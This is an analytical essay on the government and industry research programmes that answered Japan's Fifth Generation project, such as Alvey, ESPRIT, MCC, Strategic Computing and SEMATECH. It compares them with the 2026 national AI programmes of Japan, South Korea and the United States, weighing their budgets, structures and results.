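Much of the alarm came from treating targets as forecasts. MITI's committee had published targets for speed, vocabulary and accuracy, and foreign writers repeated them as descriptions of what Japan would have in the 1990s. The targets reflected what the planners hoped to achieve, or what they thought would win them a budget. To judge whether a target was likely to be met, observers needed to ask who was working on it and whether anyone knew how to do it. McCarthy asked the first question at ICOT and got a one-word answer. It was also publicly known that computers lacked common sense, and Feigenbaum said that automating the collection of expert rules would take many years.

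It was more reasonable to think that success with chips would carry over to artificial intelligence. The two projects shared a sponsor and most of their companies, and ICOT borrowed engineers from those companies much as the joint laboratory had. Two years of leadership in memory chips were good evidence that Japanese companies could finish an ambitious engineering project and manufacture the result. But the chip makers had known they were trying to build a familiar kind of memory with finer lines and more cells. No one had a comparable account of how a computer would understand a conversation. McCarthy drew this distinction in 1983. The Waterloo researchers also had some evidence for it, because one of them had found on an earlier trip that Japanese expertise was superb in production engineering but declined as the subject became more abstract, with software often weak. They reported this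 but still used the car and television industries as a guide.

Hardly anyone compared the Japanese budget with private companies' research spending, although companies reported that spending to their shareholders and a journalist could have made the comparison in an afternoon. The planned $450 million over ten years came to $45 million a year. That was less than 4 percent of IBM's research budget almost a decade earlier, which was about $1.2 billion in 1974 (at 243 yen to the dollar). Even if Japanese companies had added twice MITI's contribution, the total would have been only about 11 percent of IBM's 1974 budget. A budget that small could still produce an important discovery, but it could not pay for building an industry.

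Observers also overestimated the companies' commitment to the plan. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had met researchers whose employers sent them only under duress, yet still expected those employers to contribute at least as much money as the government. The Waterloo team noticed the same reluctance at Fujitsu two years later. The companies' doubts mattered more than the enthusiasm at ICOT because the companies would have to manufacture and sell the machines.

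Many of the people who raised the alarm stood to gain from it. Feigenbaum did research in artificial intelligence and had founded companies that sold it. Los Alamos wanted faster computers, and the Waterloo researchers wanted a Canadian programme. Kowalski's field was about to receive more money and attention than ever before. These interests were no secret, and two prominent reviews of Feigenbaum's book with McCorduck mentioned his businesses. Having a stake is not enough reason to discount these observers, because people who know a technical field well nearly always have one. McCarthy and Weizenbaum had commitments of their own. The observers' most informative reports are usually the ones that went against their own interests. Feigenbaum and McCorduck described a bare office and reluctant companies, the Waterloo team found naive work and poor speed-ups, and McCarthy, who disliked the alarm,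 conceded that the parallel machines would work.

An observer who had used all this in 1983 would have expected ICOT to build its machines but miss most of its application goals. The observer would probably not have foreseen that ordinary processors would improve quickly enough to make special-purpose computers for artificial intelligence pointless, and ICOT's engineers did not foresee it either. Such computers were selling in the United States at the time, and there was little public evidence that ordinary processors would improve so quickly.

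## The programmes that other governments launched in reply

Some twenty national programmes followed Japan's 1981 announcement of the Fifth Generation project, according to a count repeated in *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology* (Ray, 1993). Their sponsors often pointed to Japan when they asked for money. But the people behind several of the best-known programmes had wanted something similar before the Japanese plan became public, and they used Japan mainly as an argument for it. SEMATECH, an American chip consortium founded in 1987, was by contrast set up in response to a loss of market share that had already happened, and it would probably not have existed without Japanese competition.

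### A budget cut and a conference in Tokyo

Britain's Alvey Programme began in 1983 with £350 million for five years, £200 million of it from the state. It paid companies and universities to do joint research on chips, software engineering, artificial intelligence and ways of making computers easier to use. Ray, who helped evaluate the programme, calls it a direct response to the Fifth Generation project.

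*Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987), a thesis based on sixty-one interviews, gives a more complicated account. In September 1981 the Science and Engineering Research Council, which paid for much British university research, planned to cut its spending on microelectronics by a quarter over five years. Laurence Clarke of the electronics company GEC chaired one of the council's committees. He and David Thomas, who worked at a council laboratory, decided that they could best fight the cut by proposing a large national programme, an idea Thomas had already put forward that year. Two professors, Donald Michie and Robert Kowalski, were also lobbying for a special programme in artificial intelligence.

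MITI's invitation to the Tokyo conference of October 1981 arrived in the same month as the proposed cut. The Department of Industry sent six observers, who came home convinced that the Japanese were serious. In November, Clarke wrote to the department to suggest a workshop on a national programme. He needed a national programme because the research council would give his committee more money only if the council's own funders supplied it, and they were unlikely to do so for anything less.

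The workshop met at Abingdon, near Oxford, for four days in January 1982, with all six Tokyo observers present. It proposed a five-year, £250 million programme with artificial intelligence as its "single focus", but the draft budget allotted £110 million to chips and the software for designing them, and £60 million to artificial intelligence. Although the participants had adopted Japan's theme, most of the money was for other work that British researchers and companies wanted.

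Japan probably made a larger difference to the programme's political chances. Margaret Thatcher's government disapproved of the state picking industrial winners. Sir Keith Joseph, her first industry secretary, had argued before taking office that winners did not need taxpayers' money and losers wasted it. A foreign threat made it easier for such a government to pay for research in four selected technologies. When ministers announced the programme in April 1983, they said the industry had asked for an inquiry because of "the increasing threat of overseas competition" (Hansard, 1983). Without the Tokyo conference, Clarke and Thomas might have kept some of their microelectronics budget, but they seem unlikely to have got £200 million.

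### Why Britain did not join the Japanese project

Before the Tokyo conference, British officials had hoped for closer links with Japanese industry. ICL, the only sizeable British computer maker, already had an agreement with Fujitsu. But Ray reports that the Japanese considered themselves self-sufficient in hardware and were mainly interested in what British academics knew about artificial intelligence. Michie reportedly said that working with the Japanese would be like "cooperating with a vacuum cleaner".

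The conference strengthened this suspicion because its organisers wanted foreign academics to take part but did not invite foreign companies. British companies saw the project as an industrial one trying to collect foreign ideas under the name of science. The Abingdon group concluded that Britain should bring its own researchers together before considering working with Japan or the rest of Europe.

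The British were right that the exchange would have been uneven at first, but staying out did little to protect their knowledge. ICOT learned from published British research and invited British language designers to Tokyo in 1983. Britain also lost little by staying out, since ICOT's machines had no commercial future and ICOT later gave its software away.

### ESPRIT, the older European plan

Industrialists strongly influenced the committee that turned the Abingdon proposal into a full programme. Executives from GEC and Ferranti, which both made chips, suggested John Alvey of British Telecom as its chairman. The industrialist responsible for the chip section told Keliher that he had refused to write it from scratch. He instead edited a draft plan for ESPRIT, the European Community's research programme in information technology, so the British chip programme largely followed the European plan.

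The idea for ESPRIT predated the Fifth Generation project. Viscount Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, conceived it in 1979 because European companies were losing ground to American and Japanese ones and had little incentive to cooperate across borders. He brought together twelve large manufacturers, including Siemens, Philips, Olivetti, GEC and ICL. Their technical panels chose the research topics with little involvement from officials. The final proposal went to the Community's Council in May 1982, and the programme started in 1984.

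Keliher says ESPRIT was in no way a response to ICOT, and the dates support him, though the starting date alone could suggest otherwise. Japanese competition in general was still one of Davignon's reasons for proposing ESPRIT, and the alarm of 1982 may have helped him get it approved.

ESPRIT covered chips, software, office systems, advanced information processing and computer-controlled manufacturing. According to Ray, who draws on an OECD study, the companies gained mainly basic know-how and became more ambitious in their research. But much of the work was far from becoming a product, and the programme had no formal way to connect its projects to users' needs. Distance and language differences added to the cost of working together. The results were respectable for a research programme, but they did not solve the market-share problem that had worried Davignon.

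A smaller European venture was a more direct reply to ICOT. In 1984 ICL, the French company Bull and Siemens founded ECRC, a joint research centre in Munich, without government money. It had about fifty researchers, half as many as ICOT, and kept to modest projects that its owners could use. Ray notes that it could change direction as circumstances changed, which ICOT found difficult. One likely reason is that ECRC's owners were spending their own money, while MITI had told the Ministry of Finance that it would build a machine with a thousand processors and could not easily drop the plan.

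### What Alvey's evaluators found

Alvey had no central laboratory. By 1987 it had committed £150 million to 115 firms for 198 projects. A typical project lasted about three years and brought together several companies and one or more universities.

Two of the Alvey programme's sponsors commissioned *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (Guy, Ray and others, 1991). In Ray's summary, Alvey met research targets, increased the number of researchers and created lasting contacts between companies and universities. Its main disappointment was in competitiveness, since British companies lost market share while the programme ran and major firms came wholly or partly under foreign ownership.

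The industry might have done worse without Alvey, so its decline does not prove that the programme failed. The whole programme, including the firms' contributions, spent about £70 million a year, while IBM alone spent more than £3 billion a year on research and development. A programme of that size could hardly have reversed a national industry's decline. But the government had justified Alvey largely as a way to make the industry competitive, so it is fair to judge the programme partly by that aim.

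Collaboration caused some of the difficulties. The government released no money until all the partners in a project had signed an agreement about who would own the results, and many projects started late because companies negotiated these agreements cautiously. After that, any major change required the consent of the partners and the government. If a company changed its business plans and left, the remaining partners had to manage without it. Academics and companies also wanted different things from the research, and some companies had poor links between their laboratories and factories.

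Ray's main criticism is that Britain misunderstood what it was copying. In the Japanese projects that did most for competitiveness, such as the VLSI project, companies had clear targets that American firms had already set, and did most of the work close to the market on their own premises. Under Alvey, rivals were expected to share knowledge in research that was still far from a product. In Ray's view, this "asked more from collaborative research than had been achieved in Japan". He cites Fransman's survey of companies in five large Japanese programmes, in which the companies generally did not consider access to other members' knowledge a very important benefit.

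Ray's argument is convincing, although he may slightly underrate how much the VLSI engineers learned from one another, since know-how leaked between companies in the joint laboratory. His comparison also includes conditions that no research programme could have copied. Japanese electronics companies had a home market more than twice the size of Britain's and could wait longer for returns on investment. Several of them competed fiercely to sell the same products.

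British companies also had long experience of joint research, and it had not impressed them much. The director of one of the country's industrial research associations had compared running it to a dog walking on its hind legs, which is surprising to see even when done badly. MITI had taken the idea for its own research associations from these British bodies. Twenty years later, Britain was borrowing the idea back from Japan, and by then it had a much better reputation.

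Keliher is harsher than Ray. He argues that large defence and telecommunications companies shaped Alvey for their own short-term purposes, and that this made the industry more dependent on the government. He was writing before the programme ended, so his evidence concerns how people made the decisions rather than what the research achieved. His argument still fits the history of the chip section, where a handful of companies planned work that they would mostly do themselves.

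Brian Oakley, who directed Alvey from 1983 to 1987, concluded in *Look Back in Alvey* that support for research is not enough on its own to develop a high-technology industry. He credits the programme with better cooperation between industry and universities and with a pool of skilled technologists. His conclusion about the limits of research support carries more weight than his praise, because few people had a stronger interest in showing that Alvey had worked.

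### American companies and the antitrust law

In the United States, companies organised a reply before the government did. In 1982 a group of them founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a permanent research institute funded by its members. MCC built a central laboratory in Austin, Texas, and began work in 1984. Ray calls it the main private response to the Fifth Generation project, and revolutionary for an industry whose companies competed fiercely and had reason to fear the antitrust laws if they worked together.

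Congress eased those laws in 1984 with the National Cooperative Research Act, which encouraged firms in the same industry to do research jointly. Ray says at one point that changes in the law made MCC possible, and at another that private consortia helped bring about those changes. The second account fits the dates better, at least for the founding of MCC, because the companies committed themselves before the law changed. Their example gave Congress a practical reason to clarify it.

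By the end of 1995, according to Ham and colleagues, firms had registered more than 575 consortia under the act, in industries including cars, aerospace and telecommunications. Some might have existed anyway, and the number is a poor measure of how much research they did. But the reform was cheap and it lasted. It was also closer to ordinary Japanese practice than most of the expensive programmes were, because it made private contracts between companies easier, and most Japanese joint research ran under such contracts.

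MCC was initially expected to produce results only in the long term, but in the late 1980s it reorganised to give members more along the way. Ray reasonably takes MCC's survival as evidence that it was far more flexible than ICOT, but survival is a low standard for an institute meant to help its members compete with Japan. The reorganisation suggests that American companies were no more willing than Japanese ones to wait ten years for something they could use.

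Japan was more of a cause of MCC than of Alvey or ESPRIT, although the companies behind MCC were reacting to more than one Japanese project. American chip makers also set up the Semiconductor Research Corporation in 1982 to fund university research. Ray counts it as an early response to the Fifth Generation announcement, while the Computer History Museum's *1978*, a page about research consortia, connects it with Japanese progress in memory chips and disk drives. The museum's explanation is more likely, because chip makers had been complaining about the VLSI project since 1977 and had little to fear from logic programming.

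### Strategic Computing

The largest American reply came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research that might be useful to the armed forces. Between 1983 and 1993, it spent an extra $1 billion on computer research through its Strategic Computing programme (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). That was 2 to 4.5 times the cost of the Fifth Generation project, depending on the exchange rate.

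Robert Kahn, who directed DARPA's computing office, imagined the programme as a pyramid. The bottom layer was infrastructure, such as a service for making experimental chips. The layers above it were, in order, better chips, faster computers, and artificial intelligence software to run on them. The top layer was machines that could see, hear, speak and reason, with computers running ten billion instructions a second. DARPA would develop all the layers together and fit them to one another. This was more ambitious than funding good projects in each field, because a failure in one layer could leave the next with nothing to build on.

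The plan also promised the Army a robotic vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy software for managing battles. According to *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, many companies and university groups took part.

DARPA had several reasons for starting the programme, and it stressed different ones to different people. Its formal plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), opens with "critical problems in defense" and with recent advances that the agency wanted to exploit. In Congress, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, linked Kahn's ideas to Ronald Reagan's military build-up and to worries about Japanese competition. Roland and Shiman call him the programme's salesman. DARPA had been pursuing closer cooperation between people and computers since 1962, so the idea did not come from Japan, but Japanese competition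 probably helped to determine how much money Congress gave and when.

Strategic Computing never produced the intelligent machines at the top of the pyramid. Roland and Shiman write that the layers failed to connect, although some of the separate technologies were remarkably successful. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, sharply cut funding for artificial intelligence. DARPA's managers then continued the stronger parts of the programme under the name "high performance computing". DARPA commissioned the two historians' work but later withdrew its support, so they had ties to the agency but did not write its official account.

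DARPA's programme, like ICOT's, made progress with parallel computers but fell far short of its aims for machine intelligence. But DARPA had funded more than one approach and could drop the weaker ones, while ICOT had tied its hardware, language and software to logic programming.

Some of the applications also proved useful. Later work on driverless vehicles built on the Army's robotic vehicle and on related research at Carnegie Mellon University. The military used DART, a program for planning transport, during the Gulf War of 1991. Its admirers say that by 1995 it had saved as much money as DARPA had spent on artificial intelligence in thirty years. That estimate depends on a guess about what the transport would have cost without DART, but even a much smaller saving would be evidence against the view that the spending achieved nothing.

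### SEMATECH

By 1987 American chip makers could tell from their own losses, without reading Japanese planning documents, that they had a problem. They had lost most of the open market for memory chips and were losing GCA, their American supplier of steppers, to competition from Nikon and Canon. Some officials feared that American weapons would come to depend on Japanese chips.

Fourteen American companies founded SEMATECH in 1987 to improve chip manufacturing. The Defense Department, through DARPA, paid $500 million over five years, and the companies contributed about as much. The total was more than three times what Japan's VLSI project had spent, although prices had risen a good deal since.

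Webre, who assessed the SEMATECH proposal for Congress before the consortium started, thought it addressed a real weakness. A company that designs a new chip can profit from the design, but rivals can copy an improvement in manufacturing fairly easily, so each company has less reason to pay for it. Many American chip-equipment makers were also too small to afford much research. The consortium would give members early access to its results and license them to others later. Webre was less impressed by the military argument, since SEMATECH could not make companies want to sell to the Defense Department.

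SEMATECH's first plan, for chip makers to improve their manufacturing processes together, failed because they were reluctant to reveal processes that gave them an advantage over one another. In its second year, as Ham and colleagues describe, the consortium turned to joint projects between chip makers and their American equipment suppliers. The suppliers worried that their own secrets would leak, so most of these projects took place at their sites, and they usually kept the patents and other rights.

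SEMATECH had learned by trial and error what Tarui knew in 1976, that competing chip makers could work together on the machines and materials they all bought, but hardly on the processes that set them apart. The Americans might have saved a year or two if they had looked more closely at how the VLSI project divided its work.

It is less clear whether SEMATECH made its members do more research. Webre examined a plan with a budget of $250 million a year and calculated that it would raise American spending on commercial chip-manufacturing research by about a third if members did not cut their own research budgets in return. They might well do so, since it would be wasteful to pay for the consortium's experiments and then repeat them in-house.

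Total spending is also an ambiguous measure of success. A good consortium should have raised spending if the main problem was that companies did too little research because rivals would copy their work, but lowered it if the problem was that fourteen companies were all testing the same machines. The government's case for paying depended mainly on the first problem. LSI Logic, a founding member, left in January 1992, arguing that it could make better use of its subscription internally. Micron, one of the few American companies still committed to DRAMs, also withdrew.

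American firms regained the lead in semiconductors in 1993, and the government later stopped funding SEMATECH. The consortium may well have helped its members run better factories, but it cannot have been the main reason for the recovery. As with the VLSI project, which many people had credited with Japan's success, the timing is a reason for caution. The American share had already begun to rise in 1990, only a year or two after SEMATECH settled on its new research plan. Much of the recovery also came from microprocessors, while in steppers and memory the companies that eventually overtook the Japanese were Dutch and Korean.

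SEMATECH had a better starting point than the replies to the Fifth Generation project. Its members already had factories and customers, so they could find out within months whether a new machine produced more working chips. They also paid half the cost, which gave them a reason to complain when the research was of no use. Alvey's industrial members were paying too, but much of their research was years from a product, and nobody could say what share of a future market for reasoning machines Britain might lose. SEMATECH's planners also made mistakes, but they could recognise them sooner because they could measure the problem they were trying to solve.

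### Whether the money was wasted

One view is that foreign governments misread Japan, spent large sums on a race that did not exist and drew researchers into the wrong subjects. Bowen gives the best example in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*. While Strategic Computing was spending heavily on artificial intelligence, Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support. Bowen wonders what might have happened if DARPA had put the money into networks.

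The example is a little unfair to the planners. Nobody in 1983 could have known the Web was coming, and a large official programme for networks might not have produced it. Public money was also going into networks. Ray writes that the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American university research, was pivotal in keeping the United States ahead in computer networking. The foundation was expanding its spending on computing in the same years, and the alarm about Japan had helped persuade Congress to increase the budgets of such agencies.

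The criticism that these programmes narrowed research applies best to Strategic Computing, because Kahn's pyramid directed several fields towards one goal, though DARPA changed course after about four years. In Britain, Alvey probably broadened research. Several leading British researchers in artificial intelligence had left for America after a critical official report in 1972, and Alvey restored funding to the neglected field.

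The other view is that the alarm led governments to fund useful research at a tolerable price. The sums support this. Alvey cost the British state about £40 million a year. Strategic Computing's $1 billion was about a thirtieth of the $32 billion that the United States had spent by 1993 on Star Wars, Reagan's programme for shooting down missiles from space. Some of the work would also have gone ahead without the Japanese project, as ESPRIT's history shows, so only part of the cost was due to the misreading. Likewise, if Alvey's researchers would have found other money, Japan deserves less credit for the networks and skills the programme left behind.

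According to the evaluations, the programmes trained people, supported some good science and improved parallel computers, but they did not produce the competitive British and European companies that governments had promised. Their budgets were too small for that, and most of the obstacles had little to do with research.

The misreading of the VLSI project may have harmed these programmes more than the exaggerated fear of ICOT did. Japanese chip makers had won their market largely through high yields, patient investment and demanding customers at home. Governments that attributed this success to joint research had a reason to fund more of it and do nothing about the other factors. Alvey's evaluators concluded by recommending closer contact with users, better planning inside companies and patient investors.

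## National AI programmes that pool firms and computing power

As of late 2026, Japan, South Korea and the United States each have a state programme that pools resources for AI. Japan's industry ministry is funding a new company in which dozens of firms have invested. South Korea has made its AI developers compete for state-funded chips, and plans to put far more money behind a single main developer in 2027. The US Department of Energy is linking its laboratories and letting scientists use models built by private companies.

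None of the three governments has presented its programme as a bid for a decisive advantage, but some American advisers have asked for a national project with that aim.

### Japan's company with 44 investors

On 30 June 2026, METI, MITI's successor, chose a group led by the telecommunications and investment company SoftBank to develop a Japanese foundation model, a large AI model trained on a wide range of data and then adapted to many uses. According to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*, the support goes to Noetra, a company working with the state research institute AIST. SoftBank had led the founding of Noetra, then under another name, in April (TechNews, *打造國產 AI 日本政府將金援軟銀「AI 專案」*, 2026).

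The model is meant for "physical AI", which controls robots and other machinery. The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer* gives the goal as about one trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by the end of the decade. That is not especially large, as the South Korean company LG already had a model with 750 billion parameters in 2026. Size is also a poor guide to what a model can do.

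Noetra's first eight outside investors were NEC, Honda, Sony, three large banks, Nippon Steel and Kobe Steel. When it started full-scale research in July, it had money from 44 companies and organisations, most prominently manufacturers, according to Telecompaper's *Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda back Japanese multimodal AI model project*. NEC had also been a member of the VLSI project.

The VLSI project brought together five makers of the same kinds of computers and chips, while most of Noetra's known investors would use the model rather than sell one. A bank and a steelmaker have little reason to hide what they know about AI from each other. But investors in the same industry presumably still compete in their ordinary markets, so they may be reluctant to share data from their factories, and a model for robots probably needs a lot of it.

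So far Noetra mainly pools money and computing power. All data processing is to take place in Japan, partly in a data centre that SoftBank is building in a former Sharp display factory near Osaka. The Decoder cites a Japanese newspaper report that companies worry about sensitive information, such as the state of their industrial plants, reaching foreign servers. It is not yet clear how many engineers the investors will lend or how much data they will contribute.

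METI is providing 387.3 billion yen in the 2026 fiscal year, more than five times the cost of the whole VLSI project, before adjusting for inflation. Funding could total up to 1 trillion yen ($6.2 billion) over five years, but Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI*, notes that the later payments depend on progress. Chen's headline gives the full sum, much as Time did in 1983 with the planned budget of the Fifth Generation project.

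Foreign commentators have been much calmer than in 1983. The German publication The Decoder and Chen, writing for a Taiwanese one, both describe the project as an attempt to rely less on American and Chinese AI. Chen adds that Japan wants to strengthen its manufacturers. This reading fits what the government has planned to say. Jiji Press (2026), in *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China*, reported in November that revised national security documents would set the goal of becoming a leading AI nation after the United States and China.

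The same documents are to include the goal of gaining a technological advantage that makes Japan indispensable to other countries. This recalls the "bargaining power" that the Fifth Generation planners promised in 1981, and an anxious foreign reader could quote it in the same way. But a country that makes one component everyone needs can be indispensable without being able to dominate its customers, as Japanese suppliers of silicon wafers have shown.

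### South Korea's contest and its frontier programme

South Korea's science ministry launched its national foundation model project in June 2025 as a competition. It chose five teams and set a target of at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). At each stage the ministry tests the models and drops the weaker teams, and the rest get access to more GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI.

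Each team is a consortium, but the consortia do not share models or staff. In January 2026 the remaining companies published rival technology plans, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). The state pools mostly the money for chips, then divides the chips among the competing teams. In the second half of 2026 each of the three remaining teams received about 1,000 GPUs. An official cited in 안's *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (2026) put the rental value at about 40 billion won per team for six months, or 120 billion won ($90 million) in all.

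The contest has excluded some of the country's strongest developers. Naver Cloud, which many people had expected to do well, lost its place in January because it had adapted foreign models. The rules required teams to train their own from scratch, as The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* explains. The ministry then offered an extra place, but Naver Cloud and NC AI, the other company it had dropped, declined to apply, and a start-up called Motif took it.

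Motif was eliminated in August, although its model had the best score of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used set of tests. Motif scored 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG AI Research 31 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). These tests and other benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points. Experts and users awarded the rest, and a vice-minister said that Motif had done less well on practical use. This scoring is defensible for choosing a model for Korean industry, but odd for choosing one that is supposed to nearly match the world's best. Motif formally objected, but LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage were still the only teams left in October.

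By then the ministry itself doubted that the contest could close the gap with the leaders. It had asked companies and experts whether the existing method would work if each team got more GPUs. In an interview (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*), Vice-minister Ryu Je-myung said they agreed that the country had to concentrate its resources. The ministry therefore announced a separate programme for frontier AI, meaning models close to the most capable in the world.

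Korea's frontier AI programme is to begin in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state investment. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won is for training data. Private investors have to match the state's money. The state will take a share in the developer rather than pay a subsidy, so the state-owned Korea Development Bank has to examine the investment first. 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*, reports that the ministry planned to invite bids as soon as parliament passed the 2027 budget in December and to choose a developer around February.

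Single companies, consortia and specially created companies may all apply. The older contest continues, with two finalists due in February. 이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*, reports that the ministry will invite these finalists first to join the frontier programme. It is unclear whether companies that have spent more than a year trying to eliminate one another will now work together. They may be as unwilling to give up control of their products as Japan's computer makers were in 1960.

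The frontier programme's stated target is lower than its name suggests. Ryu called it unrealistic to try to compete on equal terms with American companies. He thought that public and private money together could produce a model nearly as good as China's best open models, which anyone can download and run. He also described such a model as a national security asset. His minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has warned that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI could become far wider.

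South Korean critics question the plan more than the motives behind it. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a policy centre at Gachon University, pointed out that the first project had also set out to build a frontier model, and that next year's frontier will be different from today's. The independent lawmaker Han Dong-hoon rejected the ministry's explanation that the field had changed, because American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the project started.

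Measuring progress against a leader that keeps improving is also difficult. SK Telecom's A.X K2 model scored 35 on the Artificial Analysis index in August. In early December it scored 9, while the leading model, from the American company Anthropic, scored 66, according to IT之家's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between, so the drop does not mean that the model got worse. A score 14 percent as high as the leader's also does not mean 14 percent of its ability, because weak models can bunch near the bottom of a hard test. But neither the August nor the December results give much support to the idea that the teams are near 95 percent of the leader's ability.

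LG's own figures are more encouraging. In November it reported that its newer K-EXAONE 2.5 scored slightly higher than a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on three of four tests. 이 cautions that LG ran the tests itself and compared its model with one of DeepSeek's lighter versions. K-EXAONE 2.5 also trailed GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, on three of the four.

Chinese news sites have treated the South Korean effort as an attempt to catch up. 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026) describes South Korea as hoping for a place in the global competition, and IT之家 emphasises how far behind South Korean models are. Both articles mostly relay other agencies' reports, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese officials think.

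### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The department has 17 national laboratories, including the weapons laboratories whose scientists visited Japan in 1982. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the programme draws on about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff and connects the laboratories' supercomputers, data and instruments.

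Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the Genesis Mission's company partners include Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. A consortium of companies, laboratories and universities helps its members find partners and sign agreements, and runs working groups on subjects such as data standards and robotics, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Consortium*. The companies have not merged their research, and the arrangement is closer to a trade association than to a joint laboratory.

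The shared part is a computing platform. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a recorded demonstration of it that the department showed at a summit in July 2026. A scientist signs on once, picks an available AI model and can then use it with the laboratories' data and simulation programs. The department is thus pooling its own data and computers and buying access to the companies' models. The companies still have to compete for users, who can choose among the models.

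Most of the research consists of separate projects. In July, the Department of Energy announced 278 awards to teams from 342 institutions and set aside $293 million for these and later awards. In October, it announced six smaller projects and 12 larger awards worth $159 million, and put the first year's total at 297 projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

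The October announcement uses "Super Intelligence" almost everywhere that earlier ones used "AI". AI researchers usually use that term for machines far more capable than any human, but the projects include a simulation of an experimental fusion device, enzyme design and radiation-resistant chips. A foreign analyst who relied on the title would badly misjudge what the department was funding.

The programme mainly aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the programme, has also promised quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028 and commercially viable fusion power plants in the 2030s. These targets deserve the same caution as MITI's 1981 targets. More computing can speed up the search for a better magnet or material, but nobody can schedule all the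 discoveries fusion power still needs.

Gil has complained that discussion of the mission is "overly centric on the AI", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. He wants laboratories to start from physics or chemistry and use AI as an instrument. The projects mostly take this approach, but some of the programme's work is military. Scientific American (2026) reports that seven of its first 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, and the agency that runs the weapons programme is to work on classified AI.

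The only clear foreign response to the Genesis Mission so far has been Japan's decision to join. Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reports that Japan and the Energy Department agreed in June 2026 on a $1 billion information-sharing partnership. Japan evidently sees no conflict between this and its effort to rely less on American AI. However, an ally's reaction is weak evidence of how a rival will react. Gil speaks of a race with China, and the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) summarises the programme as "building the world's most powerful scientific platform".

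The mission's future is less certain than such language suggests. In June Gil still wanted Congress to pass a law establishing the programme and provide more money for research. In November he was disputing reports that his office was diverting other research funds to the programme, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). If the reports are right, part of the Genesis budget is existing research money.

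### What the budgets can buy

| Programme | State money | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Noetra, Japan | 387.3 billion yen ($2.4 billion) | Fiscal 2026 |
| Noetra, Japan | Up to 1 trillion yen ($6.2 billion) | Five years, including fiscal 2026 |
| South Korea's model contest | 120 billion won ($90 million) in GPU time | Second half of 2026 |
| South Korea's frontier programme | 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) | From March 2027 |
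| Genesis Mission | $5 billion from several agencies | Unclear |

The $5 billion figure for the Genesis Mission comes from Washenko (2026), *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*. It is far more than the awards announced so far and probably includes spending on computers and other agencies' research.

Private spending is far larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count reported by Tom's Hardware. At that rate they would spend South Korea's frontier budget in less than two days. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because much of the money buys computing for paying customers. But even if only a tenth of it went into developing AI models, that would still be more than six times Japan's first-year aid, South Korea's frontier budget and the Genesis total combined.

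A smaller budget can still produce a useful model. Later developers can learn from published methods and open models, and Noetra needs to serve Japanese factories rather than beat every competitor. Motif ranked tenth in the world on the August index with a small research staff, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). Given these budgets, it is very hard to see how Japan or South Korea could overtake the American companies by outspending them. The Genesis Mission has less need to outspend those companies because it can use their models.

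### China and the proposals for an American national project

The Chinese state does not appear to have merged the country's AI laboratories into one programme. Separate companies, including DeepSeek and the developer of GLM, were still releasing rival models in late 2026. This competition is fairly good evidence against a complete merger, but it cannot rule out a smaller secret programme. Since 2022 the government has also steered new data centres towards chosen regions under a plan called "East Data, West Computing", and it wants to link them into a national network. Such a network would let the state direct computing power more easily, but companies could also rent time on it for their own competing projects. Jacob Helberg, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, said in 2024 that China was racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least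 as capable as people at every mental task. Critics replied that the commission had shown little evidence of a state race to AGI, and that Chinese policy put more weight on spreading AI through industry.

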